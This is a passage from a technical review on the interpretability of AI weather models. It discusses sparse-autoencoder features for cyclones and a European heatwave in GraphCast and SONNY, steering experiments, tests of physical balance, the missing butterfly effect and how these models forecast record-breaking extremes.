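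Each of these experiments explains one event. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, a 2026 study of an AI model's forecasts, found that the regions where small changes most affected a storm's track differed among three tropical cyclones. Heatwaves may vary as much. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to create 1,000 possible 66-hour histories that all end in the 2021 heatwave. The Z500 maps at the start of these histories varied almost as much as ordinary forecasts do after 66 hours. However, every history began 0.4 to 5.8 °C warmer than the real one and stayed warm instead of heating up rapidly, so some of them may be impossible.

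Researchers would have to repeat the denial experiments for many heatwaves and for ordinary summer weather to find out whether Europe and North America regularly contribute to heat in South China. If erasing European anomalies typically changed South China's temperature by 1 or 2 °C a week later, Europe would be a general influence on the region's weather, not a special cause of its heatwaves.

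## Do AI weather models contain internal features for cyclones, heatwaves and blocks?

Experiments on the inputs can show that a forecast depends on the weather over Europe or on moist air west of Portugal, but not how the model uses that information. To make a forecast, an AI weather model converts its input into millions of internal numbers. Since 2025, researchers have been searching these numbers for recognisable weather systems, mostly tropical cyclones in GraphCast.

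Researchers compare a weather model's internal activations with records of past storms to find out whether the activations contain information about a cyclone. They have to change the activations while the model runs, and see how the forecast responds, to find out whether the forecast depends on that information.

### Inside GraphCast

GraphCast forecasts the weather six hours ahead from the present weather and the weather six hours earlier. It first transfers these maps to a mesh of 40,962 points, called nodes, which lie roughly 110 km apart. Each node holds a list of 512 numbers, its activations. In each of 16 layers, the nodes receive messages from the nodes they are connected to, some nearby and some thousands of kilometres away, and update their activations:

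new v = v + update(v, messages from connected nodes)

Here v is the list of activations at one node. After the last layer, GraphCast converts the activations back into weather maps. A single layer contains about 21 million activations, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

### Reading extreme heat with a probe

A probe is a small model that learns to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a place is extremely hot, researchers usually use logistic regression, as in the forecast of lasting blocks from two highs:

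p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

Here the inputs are the activations in v, and w is the list of their weights. If the probe works on new data, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) trained such probes to recognise places in Europe where the air temperature 2 m above the ground exceeded a high percentile. The probes' inputs were the activations that Aurora's first stage, the encoder, produces from weather maps.

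| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| 90th percentile | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| 95th percentile | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| 99th percentile | 89.2% | 79.5% |

The results only weakly support Richards and Balan's conclusion that Aurora represents extreme heat but represents the rarest cases less well. The 2 m temperature is one of Aurora's inputs, so the probes mainly show that the encoder doesn't discard it. Recall may have fallen at the highest threshold because the probe had fewer training examples, even if Aurora represents such heat well. The data also cover only two and a half days in July 2024, so they include only a single spell of weather.

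Another approach is to find the directions in which the activations vary most, without specifying in advance what they should represent. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) did this with a small version of Aurora, for the United States in 2005. The main direction separated winter from summer and accounted for 24% of the variation. Storm days didn't form a separate group, but there were only 17 of them, and the researchers summarised the activations over the whole country, which would dilute the signal of a single storm. Even with more data, rare events probably contribute too little to the overall variation for this method to find them.

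### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are often hard to interpret because a network can spread one piece of information over many of them. Suppose a node held only two numbers, and GraphCast represented dry land as (1, 0), night as (0, 1) and a cyclone as (0.7, 0.7). The first number is high both over dry land and in a cyclone, so it can't identify a cyclone by itself. Even with both numbers, (0.7, 0.7) could mean either a cyclone or fairly dry land at night. A sparse autoencoder is designed on the assumption that only a few items from a large dictionary are present at any one place, so it favours the single cyclone over the combination of dry land and night.

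MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast. The main one has 4,096 dictionary items and allows 32 of them to be active at each node:

α = TopK( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec α + b

The matrix W_enc turns a node's 512 activations, v, into 4,096 scores, one for each internal feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives α, the strengths of the active features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, stored as a column of W_dec. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant b to make the reconstruction v̂ as close as possible to v.

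The researchers ran GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5 data at six-hour intervals and recorded the activations at layer 8, halfway through the model. This gave about 2.4 billion lists of 512 numbers. The autoencoder received no information about what weather was present, so someone had to work out what each feature meant.

### A cyclone feature

To find features for extreme weather, MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset in which volunteers had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocks on weather maps. They trained a separate probe for each feature, with the strength of that feature at a node as its only input. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall:

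F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best cyclone feature, number 3243, had an F1 of 0.48 for 2019–2021. If its precision and recall were equal, it would mark about half of the cyclone nodes, and about half of the nodes it marked would lie outside the labelled cyclones. It was active in all major ocean basins where cyclones occur, and it tracked storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

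The best single activation scored only 0.01, but it may still contain a fair amount of information about cyclones, though not enough to locate them. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the score as essentially random, which somewhat understates it. There are about 10,000 nodes without a cyclone for every node with one, so marking every node would score just 0.0002. A probe that found 90% of the cyclone nodes and wrongly marked only 2% of the others would score about 0.01.

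The gap was much smaller for atmospheric rivers. The best single activation scored 0.30, which was still worse than the best feature from all but one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers are closely tied to the amount of water vapour, which a single activation could represent. A stricter benchmark for both kinds of event would be a probe that uses all 512 activations together. (Work on language models has also revived interest in single units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that the hidden units inside a language model's layers are often interpretable. These differ from the 512 activations tested here, which GraphCast passes from one layer to the next.)

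### Sea ice, rainforests and the model's own mesh

An autoencoder can also find features nobody was looking for. MacMillan and Ouellette found some that were active over deserts by day, along the tropical rain belt, and over the rainforests of the Amazon, Africa and Indonesia. Two others followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast neither receives nor forecasts sea ice, so the researchers suggest it infers the ice from the weather.

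They caution that this is only a correlation. Air temperature is one of GraphCast's inputs, and a feature for very cold air over the sea would also follow the ice edge through the seasons. Comparing years with similar temperatures but different amounts of ice would help separate these explanations.

Some of the features an autoencoder finds come from the weather data rather than from anything the model has learned. To check for this, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, which can't forecast the weather. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, but most of them marked certain regions of the globe. The trained model's features corresponded more closely to weather systems, though the researchers judged this by eye. Testing the random model's features on cyclones would be a better control, because an intense storm stands out in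 the input and even a random network's features might respond to it.

Other features have no physical meaning. Some are active at particular nodes of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, so nodes from the early stages have more and longer connections than the rest.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether GraphCast needs its mesh features. They identified these features by rotating the weather maps east or west, which moves weather features but leaves mesh features in place. Setting one mesh feature to zero raised the error of two-day Z500 forecasts by 1.5 m, or 19%, averaged over six starting dates. Removing a feature that marked land and covered a similar area had almost no effect, and many other mesh features mattered less than the one tested first.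 A forecast can therefore depend heavily on a feature that corresponds to nothing in the atmosphere, so a feature's importance to the forecast is no evidence that it has a physical meaning.

### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

A feature that matches cyclones might still play no part in forecasting them. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette steered feature 3243 during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. They started from 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to intensify rapidly, and ran GraphCast for 40 six-hour steps. At each step, they multiplied the strength of the feature at layer 8 by 1 + γ and left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This amounts to

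changed v = v + γ α₃₂₄₃ d₃₂₄₃

where α₃₂₄₃ is the feature's strength at a node and d₃₂₄₃ is its direction. They tried values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5.

Increasing γ strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure. At 0.5, the storm kept intensifying until it was physically impossible. At the other settings, it kept roughly the same path and weakened after landfall as usual. The other cyclones tested responded similarly. This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecasts of cyclone strength depend on the direction d₃₂₄₃. But multiplying a strength of zero gives zero, so the experiment can't create a cyclone where the feature is inactive, and it doesn't show how GraphCast forecasts cyclone formation.

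The researchers also checked whether the altered storms obeyed three physical laws. The first is hydrostatic balance, in which pressure p falls with height z according to the weight of the air (ρ is its density and g is gravity):

∂p/∂z = −ρg

The second is conservation of mass. Where the horizontal winds v_h bring air together, it has to escape upwards or downwards, at a rate given by the vertical motion ω:

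∇·v_h + ∂ω/∂p = 0

The third is gradient wind balance, which holds approximately around the centre of a cyclone. The inward push of the pressure difference balances the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a pressure level, r is the distance from the centre, v is the speed of the wind around it, and f depends on latitude. At 100 km from Ida's centre, a wind of 30 m/s requires Z to rise by about 11 m over 10 km, and a wind of 40 m/s requires about 19 m. Adding wind to the map without adjusting Z would break this relationship.

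The altered forecasts largely satisfied all three laws, except at the most extreme settings. At moderate settings, steering changed the winds and the pressure together, in nearly the right proportion. However, GraphCast has eight more layers after the steered one, and it learned to produce maps that resemble those in ERA5, which are close to balance. These later layers may restore the balance after almost any moderate disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that their checks may reflect this correction more than the model's internal concept of a cyclone.

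Steering other features by the same amount would help to rule this out. Gu and Last added controls of this kind, using the same autoencoder and seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. They labelled one feature "convection" and another "low-level vorticity" (spin) because each was active where ERA5 showed unusually strong rising air or spin. They then changed each feature's strength s within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position:

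new s = s + (k − 1) × max(s − s_normal, 0)

Setting k = 0 returns the feature to its normal strength for that place and season, and setting k above 1 amplifies the excess. Returning the convection feature to normal reduced the forecast fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For control features that were active about as often worldwide, the reduction was less than 0.1 hPa.

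Inside the storms, the control features were only about 2% as strong as the convection features, so returning them to normal hardly changed the activations. This makes them a poor control. The comparison shows that features active in a storm affect it more than features that are nearly absent from it, but not that the labels "convection" and "vorticity" are right. Changes of equal size in random directions would be a stricter control, but Gu and Last ran these only for a group of three convection features, not for the single features compared here.

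GraphCast tends to forecast too little intensification, so Gu and Last also amplified the two features to see whether the forecasts improved. With the best value of k for each storm, the median reduction in pressure error was 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the vorticity feature. But a forecaster wouldn't know the best value in advance. When the researchers chose k for each storm from the other six, amplifying the convection feature raised the median error from 6.4 to 7.4 hPa, while amplifying the vorticity feature lowered it to 2.5 hPa. Adding the average error of the other six storms to the unaltered forecast did slightly better, at 2.3 hPa. So an improved forecast doesn't show that the feature was the source of the error, since almost anything that deepens the storm will help.

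### Other layers and retrained autoencoders

All these results come from one autoencoder at one layer. An autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a second run can divide the same activations into different features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, therefore trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, 80 in all. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 points in time. Here F1 measured the overlap between the nodes where a feature was active and the area of strong winds in the official storm records.

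At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five autoencoders. The top of this range is close to the earlier result, although the storm records and years were different. The lead over the second-best feature varied more, from 0.027 to 0.308, so some autoencoders have one clear cyclone feature while others have two that match cyclones almost equally well. A cyclone feature found in GraphCast therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder happened to divide up the activations.

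How well the best feature matches a storm also changes over the storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the leading feature was weak and patchy while the storm was developing. Its F1 score reached 0.846 on 1 September, when the storm was intense, and fell as the storm weakened. Such a feature might be little help in studying how cyclones begin.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how many features contain information about each property of a cyclone. They gave each feature a share p of the total score for that property and used

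effective number of features = 1 / Σp²

This number is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four features share it equally. In one of the layer 8 autoencoders, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the shape of the pressure field and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure probably reflects the scoring method more than GraphCast. The intensity score compares a feature's strength with the storm's intensity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a feature that always had the same moderate strength inside cyclones could score well without following their intensity.

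Comparing layers suggests that GraphCast moves a cyclone towards its forecast position gradually, over several layers. In the first seven layers, the best feature's position matched the cyclone's present position at least as well as its position six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better. The match with the pressure field changed in the same way from layer 9. A cyclone often moves about 100 km in six hours, roughly the distance between neighbouring nodes, so only a large sample could reveal this shift. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence by converting the activations of intermediate layers into weather maps.

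Features for atmospheric rivers may be similarly persistent. Liu and colleagues cite *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), which found features that track a river's intensity and recur through the model's layers. Liu and colleagues note that such matches, including their own, "establish correspondence rather than use". Only an intervention such as steering can show whether the forecast relies on a feature.

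The size of the dictionary also matters. MacMillan and Ouellette found the best cyclone features in dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 items, and they suspect that larger ones split cyclones into several regional types. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such splitting isn't inevitable. It compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items for two models that represent text. Larger dictionaries kept many of the features in smaller ones, and sufficiently large ones contained both general and specific versions. If this held for GraphCast, a large enough dictionary would contain both general and regional cyclone features. The larger GraphCast dictionaries may have needed more training, since some still contained many unused features at the end of training.

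### One heatwave feature

The only reported heatwave feature comes from SONNY, a smaller AI weather model studied in Cheon (2026), *Beyond Linear Superposition*. Cheon proposed a new kind of sparse autoencoder that learns a separate curve for each feature. A feature can, for example, stay near zero until a high-pressure system becomes strong and then rise steeply. The benchmark, a linear autoencoder, sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Cheon argues that the learned curves are needed because weather events such as blocking involve thresholds.

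Feature 590 of the new autoencoder was active over western Europe. Its strongest test day was 27 June 2019, at the height of a record-breaking heatwave, when its active area closely overlapped the blocking high on the Z500 map. The best match in the linear autoencoder was 51° away, over the Middle East.

Cheon found this feature by ranking features by how geographically concentrated they were and comparing the promising ones with known events, not by testing which ones recognise heatwaves. There were only about 50 test days and 975 usable features in the autoencoder. If the features' strongest days were spread evenly, about 20 would peak on any given day by chance, so one peaking over Europe during a European heatwave is weak evidence that it detects heatwaves. A score like the F1 for cyclones, calculated over many summers, would show how often the feature misses heatwaves or is active without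 one.

The heat and the block were in the same place on 27 June, so even a perfect match on that day couldn't show which of them the feature represents. Testing the feature on a winter block and on a hot spell without a block would help to tell them apart.

Cheon also reports that the new autoencoder had 975 "alive" features out of 1,024 and the linear one only 566, and takes this as evidence that weather features are nonlinear. But the two counts use different criteria. A linear feature counted as alive if it was ever active, while a feature of the new autoencoder counted if its learned curve rose or fell far enough, regardless of whether it was active on the test days. The linear autoencoder might also have done better with training methods that keep features from falling out of use, such as the one MacMillan and Ouellette used, so its lack of a heatwave feature doesn't show that a linear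 autoencoder can't find one.

Cheon then steered the feature in 24-hour forecasts for 25–29 June 2019 by adding its direction d₅₉₀ to the activations:

changed v = v + k d₅₉₀

At k = 2, Europe was 1.42 °C warmer on average, and parts of France and Iberia were more than 3 °C warmer. Z500 changed along with the temperature, and surface pressure fell. This resembles the pattern that Buschow and colleagues linked to heatwaves, in which a shallow heat low sits beneath a high.

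The response shows that this direction affects European temperatures in SONNY's forecasts. But Cheon made the change in the model's last main block, where little computation remains before the output. The warming was also almost exactly proportional to k, as we would expect if the remaining steps simply converted the direction into a warmer map. Steering an earlier layer would better test whether the feature helps the model predict heatwaves. Cheon also reports no results for other directions, so we can't tell how unusual the response is.

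Cheon looked in the first layer for features related to feature 590, to trace its origins, and describes two of them as a circuit that drives it. Over 500 days in 2016 and 2017, one had a correlation of 0.90 with feature 590 and the other had a correlation of −0.90. Those days include all seasons, so three features that only distinguished summer from winter could produce the same correlations. The season was also the main source of variation in Aurora's activations. Removing the seasonal cycle would be a simple way to test this explanation, and changing the two early features would show whether they affect feature 590.

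### The search for a blocking feature

MacMillan and Ouellette also looked for a blocking feature in GraphCast but didn't find one. The best probe from any of their autoencoders had an F1 of only 0.1. This may be no better than chance, depending on how much of the globe the labelled blocks cover. If they covered 5% of the nodes, for example, a probe that marked every node as blocked would also score about 0.1.

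One likely reason is that a block is defined by how long it lasts. GraphCast receives two weather maps six hours apart, and they may look the same whether a high has been in place for one day or five. It also forecasts only six hours ahead at each step, so it may not need a feature that separates blocks from other strong highs. This fits the earlier result from a miniature AI weather model, which could forecast blocks without any in its training data because they behave much like other weather.

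The probes could also have missed a representation of blocks because each used only one feature at one node. A block can be thousands of kilometres across, with calm air at its centre and strong winds around its edge, so GraphCast may represent it through a combination of features at many nodes. The search also covered only layer 8, and researchers don't fully agree on which highs count as blocks. A probe that combines features over a large area, and perhaps over several forecast steps, would be a fairer test.

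The closest result to a blocking feature so far is a pattern in GraphCast's activations that follows ordinary waves on the jet stream. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) selected a trough over North America on 9 March 2016 and found the direction in which the activations varied most around it. Across the northern mid-latitudes, activations along this direction were negative west of each trough and positive east of it. A day later, during a major blocking event, the pattern had moved with the troughs.

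This may simply reflect the north-south wind that GraphCast receives as an input. In the Northern Hemisphere, the wind generally blows from the north on the western side of a trough and from the south on the eastern side. Tempest and colleagues present their results as preliminary and intend the tool mainly for generating hypotheses.

### From features to a calculation

The steering experiments show that GraphCast represents cyclones internally and that its forecasts depend on this representation. They don't show how GraphCast gets from the conditions before a storm, such as warm, moist air, to a forecast that the storm will intensify. To explain this, researchers need to know which earlier activations produce the cyclone feature and how later layers use it.

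One of Gu and Last's experiments seems to link convection and vorticity features to the cyclone feature. In forecasts of Hurricane Ida, they doubled the strength of three convection features or three vorticity features at every step. After 48 hours, the total strength of the cyclone feature had risen from about 115 to 163 with convection and to 190 with vorticity. It was 213 when GraphCast received the ERA5 weather at every step. But all of these features are in layer 8, so GraphCast doesn't calculate the cyclone feature from the others within a single step. Steering deepened the storm, and the cyclone feature probably strengthened because GraphCast received that deeper storm as input at the next step.

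Researchers who study language models use activation patching to trace a calculation through a network. It could be combined with the denial experiments on heatwaves in four steps:

1. Run a forecast that contains the event.
2. Erase a suspected precursor from the starting state and run the forecast again.
3. Repeat the second forecast, but copy in some of the activations from the first, for example those over the Atlantic at layer 5.
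4. Measure how much of the event returns.

The usual score is

patch score = (patched − erased) / (full − erased)

Suppose the full forecast is 6 °C above normal, and erasing the trough west of Iberia reduces this to 2 °C. If restoring the full forecast's activations over the Atlantic raises it to 5 °C, the score is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. Those activations would carry most of the trough's influence on the forecast. Repeating the test for other layers and regions would show how that influence moves through the network.

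According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence of this kind would show that copying in the activations restores the event, that removing them eliminates it, and that both results hold for cases not used in the search. It would also show that a simpler version of the proposed calculation can replace the original. Even then, the copied activations may contain several related quantities, such as the height and wind of the same trough, and the test can't separate their effects. The network may also have more than one way of producing the same forecast, so removing one could have little effect.

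## Do networks that forecast extremes follow the physics of the atmosphere?

Tracing every step GraphCast takes from a trough over the Atlantic to heat over France would explain the heat only if those steps matched what happens in the atmosphere. The Lorenz-63 benchmark showed that a good forecast doesn't guarantee such a match. Researchers therefore also test the physics of AI weather models directly, often with problems whose answers they know from theory.

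### Disturbing an average winter

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four such problems. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any day in the training data, and added one local disturbance. Pangu-Weather would change the average weather even without a disturbance, so they subtracted that change at every step:

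x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [ N(x̄) − x̄ ]

Here N is one step of the model and x̄ is the average weather. If x starts at x̄, it stays there, so anything that develops comes from the disturbance.

Hakim and Masanam found that disturbances in the model spread outwards gradually, much as theory predicts. They had expected the model to fail because signals in the atmosphere travel at limited speeds, but nothing in the training prevents a change over the Pacific from affecting the whole globe in the next step.

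In the hardest test, researchers lowered the 500 hPa level by 100 m over part of the North Pacific without adding any wind. Air should then start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it until it circles the low. After one hour, air in the model was flowing inwards at about 5 m/s. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 m/s and turned clockwise. After six hours, it blew almost along the lines of equal height, and the low had partly filled, to 58 m below normal.

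The other tests also gave physically realistic results. A trough on the Pacific jet stream grew into a wave train that reached western North America within four days, and a surface storm formed east of the trough. Weak, steady heating of the tropical air set off wave trains in both hemispheres. Lows over the subtropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if they started at least about 5 hPa deep, and a strong low decayed when the researchers removed all moisture from the air.

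This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned how waves travel along the jet, which denial experiments like those on the South China heatwave depend on. But the agreement is qualitative. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they could have missed a wave train that was much too strong or too weak. None of the four tests involved a long-lasting block.

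### Do the wind and the pressure fit together?

Away from the equator and well above the ground, the wind is close to geostrophic balance, in which the push of the pressure difference and the effect of the Earth's rotation cancel. The balanced wind speed is

V = (g / f) × slope of the pressure level

where g is gravity and f depends on latitude. At 45°N, a slope of 200 m in 1,000 km requires a wind of about 19 m/s. Most AI weather models predict height and wind as separate quantities, so the two can disagree. To measure the disagreement, researchers subtract the balanced wind from the forecast wind and calculate

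imbalance = average speed of the remainder / average speed of the balanced wind

Some imbalance between wind and height is normal, for example where the flow curves sharply. Bonavita, in *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts with ERA5 at lead times from 12 hours to five days. Both parts of the wind were too weak and tended to weaken further with lead time, a sign that the forecast maps were too smooth. The wind and height also became less consistent with each other.

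*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* examines how balance develops inside GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. The last stage of each model, the decoder, converts activations into weather maps. It can't read activations from earlier layers properly, because the same information may lie along different directions there. Beylich and colleagues therefore trained a translator for each layer i:

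v_final ≈ Wᵢ vᵢ + bᵢ

The matrix Wᵢ and the constants bᵢ are the same everywhere on the globe. The researchers fitted them to activations from about 1,170 forecasts per model, without changing the models. Where a model changes its internal resolution, they used two or three translators in a row. Passing the translated activations to the decoder gives a map of the forecast as it stands at that layer.

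Much of the forecast was already present before the first layer. When all 16 of GraphCast's layers were skipped, the predicted change in Z500 still had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in the full forecast. The correlation was 0.61 for Aurora and ArchesWeather. The layers then refined the forecast from large scales to small ones. In GraphCast, the typical wavelength of the changes to Z500 fell from about 3,000 km to less than 600 km. In one example forecast, the early layers changed Z500 by up to about 30 m and the late layers changed it by about 4 m.

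Highs and lows more than about 1,000 km across were close to balance from the start, with an imbalance of 0.2 or less in GraphCast and Aurora. ArchesWeather started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 in its final layers. For smaller features, the imbalance fell by about 30% through each model and ended near the ERA5 value. The finished forecasts were about as balanced as ERA5 data smoothed to the same level of detail.

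These results are encouraging for research on blocks, which are large. However, the translators learned to imitate final activations, which already correspond to balanced maps, so some of the balance that appears in the early layers may come from the translators. Beylich and colleagues also examined only single steps of 6 or 24 hours, so their results don't show whether the inconsistency Bonavita found over five days persists in these models.

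*Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examines forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Several AI models produced height maps so noisy that the balanced wind calculated from them was unrealistic. Smoothing to a resolution of about 1° removed the noise, but the peak winds were still weaker than in the physics-based models. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) reports a similar problem in another AI model's forecasts of Storm Poly. Smoothing also brought the wind and height in those forecasts closer to balance.

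An explanation that relies on small features, such as the oscillations that improved forecasts of French heatwaves, therefore needs more caution than one that relies on a broad area of high pressure. Changes to training may reduce this problem. In *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025), a model trained with constraints on its internal activations kept a steadier balance over 30-day forecasts than a comparison model.

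### Tiny errors that don't grow

In high-resolution physics-based models, a tiny error in the starting state grows and, within hours, changes where thunderstorms form. The differences spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, even with almost perfect data.

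Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and the ensemble model GenCast. They ran five forecasts with each model from 26 June 2021, using starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. For comparison, they used ICON, a physics-based model with a grid fine enough (2.5 km) to simulate thunderstorms.

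None of the six AI models reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences grew slowly from the start, as if there were no limit to how far ahead the atmosphere could be predicted. In others, they grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the researchers ran the model on a different type of processor.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out the small, fast processes through which errors grow. The paper first shows that a network trained on ERA5 can predict the weather backwards in time, with useful skill to 6.5 days into the past compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based model can't do this, because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow very rapidly.

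They then trained 12 networks of identical design on Lorenz-96, a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks differed only in how much of the system the training data included. With complete data, errors grew rapidly and the backward runs blew up, as they should. But the forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network that had seen only the slow variables at long intervals.

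Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version with 24-hour steps had slow error growth and useful skill for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps had rapid error growth and useful skill for only 2.0 days. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Lorenz-96 experiment because the one-hour version needs 24 steps to forecast each day, and every step adds error.

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, AI weather models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small-scale processes without simulating those processes. A network could then correctly forecast that condensation over the Pacific will strengthen a ridge, as it did in 2021, without representing individual clouds. Researchers who look inside the network for every step in the physical process might find some missing.

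The absence of the butterfly effect does little harm to ordinary forecasts, because the effect becomes dominant only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, according to an estimate cited by Selz and Craig. Its absence matters more when researchers trace small changes over several weeks. Vonich and Hakim found starting states that gave GraphCast some skill up to 33 days ahead, well beyond the usual two-week limit. Part of that skill may exist only because GraphCast preserves small differences that thunderstorms would have scrambled in the real atmosphere.

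### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

A network has to extrapolate when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested this extrapolation with local records. These were the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind at each land grid point for each calendar month over 1979–2017. The ERA5 data for 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

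Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, at most lead times. On record-breaking days, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues conclude that the AI forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data.

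The shortfall could also grow because the single forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the possible temperatures. Suppose the record is 41 °C and the day's weather could lead to either 38 or 42 °C with equal probability. The best forecast is then 40 °C, which is 2 °C too low whenever the record is broken. If the two possible temperatures are 36 and 44 °C, the best forecast is still 40 °C, but the shortfall is 4 °C. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecasts are as good as possible and have no ceiling.

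HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 42 °C on some of these days and 38 °C on others. It would catch more records but also raise more false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in forecasts for 2022 made one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of forecast heat records that were false alarms |
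|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

The ranking of the models depends on how heavily the score penalises each kind of error. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by reporting that HRES also had better precision for the same recall. But they judged HRES against different reference data from most of the AI models, and a later study found that the choice of reference data can change the ranking for temperature.

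A local record is also a fairly easy test of extrapolation, because the same weather may have occurred elsewhere. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, possibly because it had learned from similar events in other regions. Storms stronger than any in the training data are harder to forecast. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such extreme storms.

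AI methods can still produce storms beyond the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) altered Hurricane Fiona, a 2022 storm, using the kind of gradient search that had made the 2021 heatwave hotter. The altered storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. No observed storm can be used to confirm whether the atmosphere would have responded in the same way.

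### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer AI models produce ensembles, so they can give a record some probability even when their average forecast stays below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, which is based on GenCast.

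A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. The reduction suggests that many of the missed records came from biases in local temperature and too narrow a range of forecasts. The physics-based model may have forecast the high-pressure systems themselves quite well.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast. Two days ahead, the ensembles scored 18–34% better than ECMWF on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three of the ensembles scored 16–19% better than ECMWF, and the small GenCast scored 29% worse.

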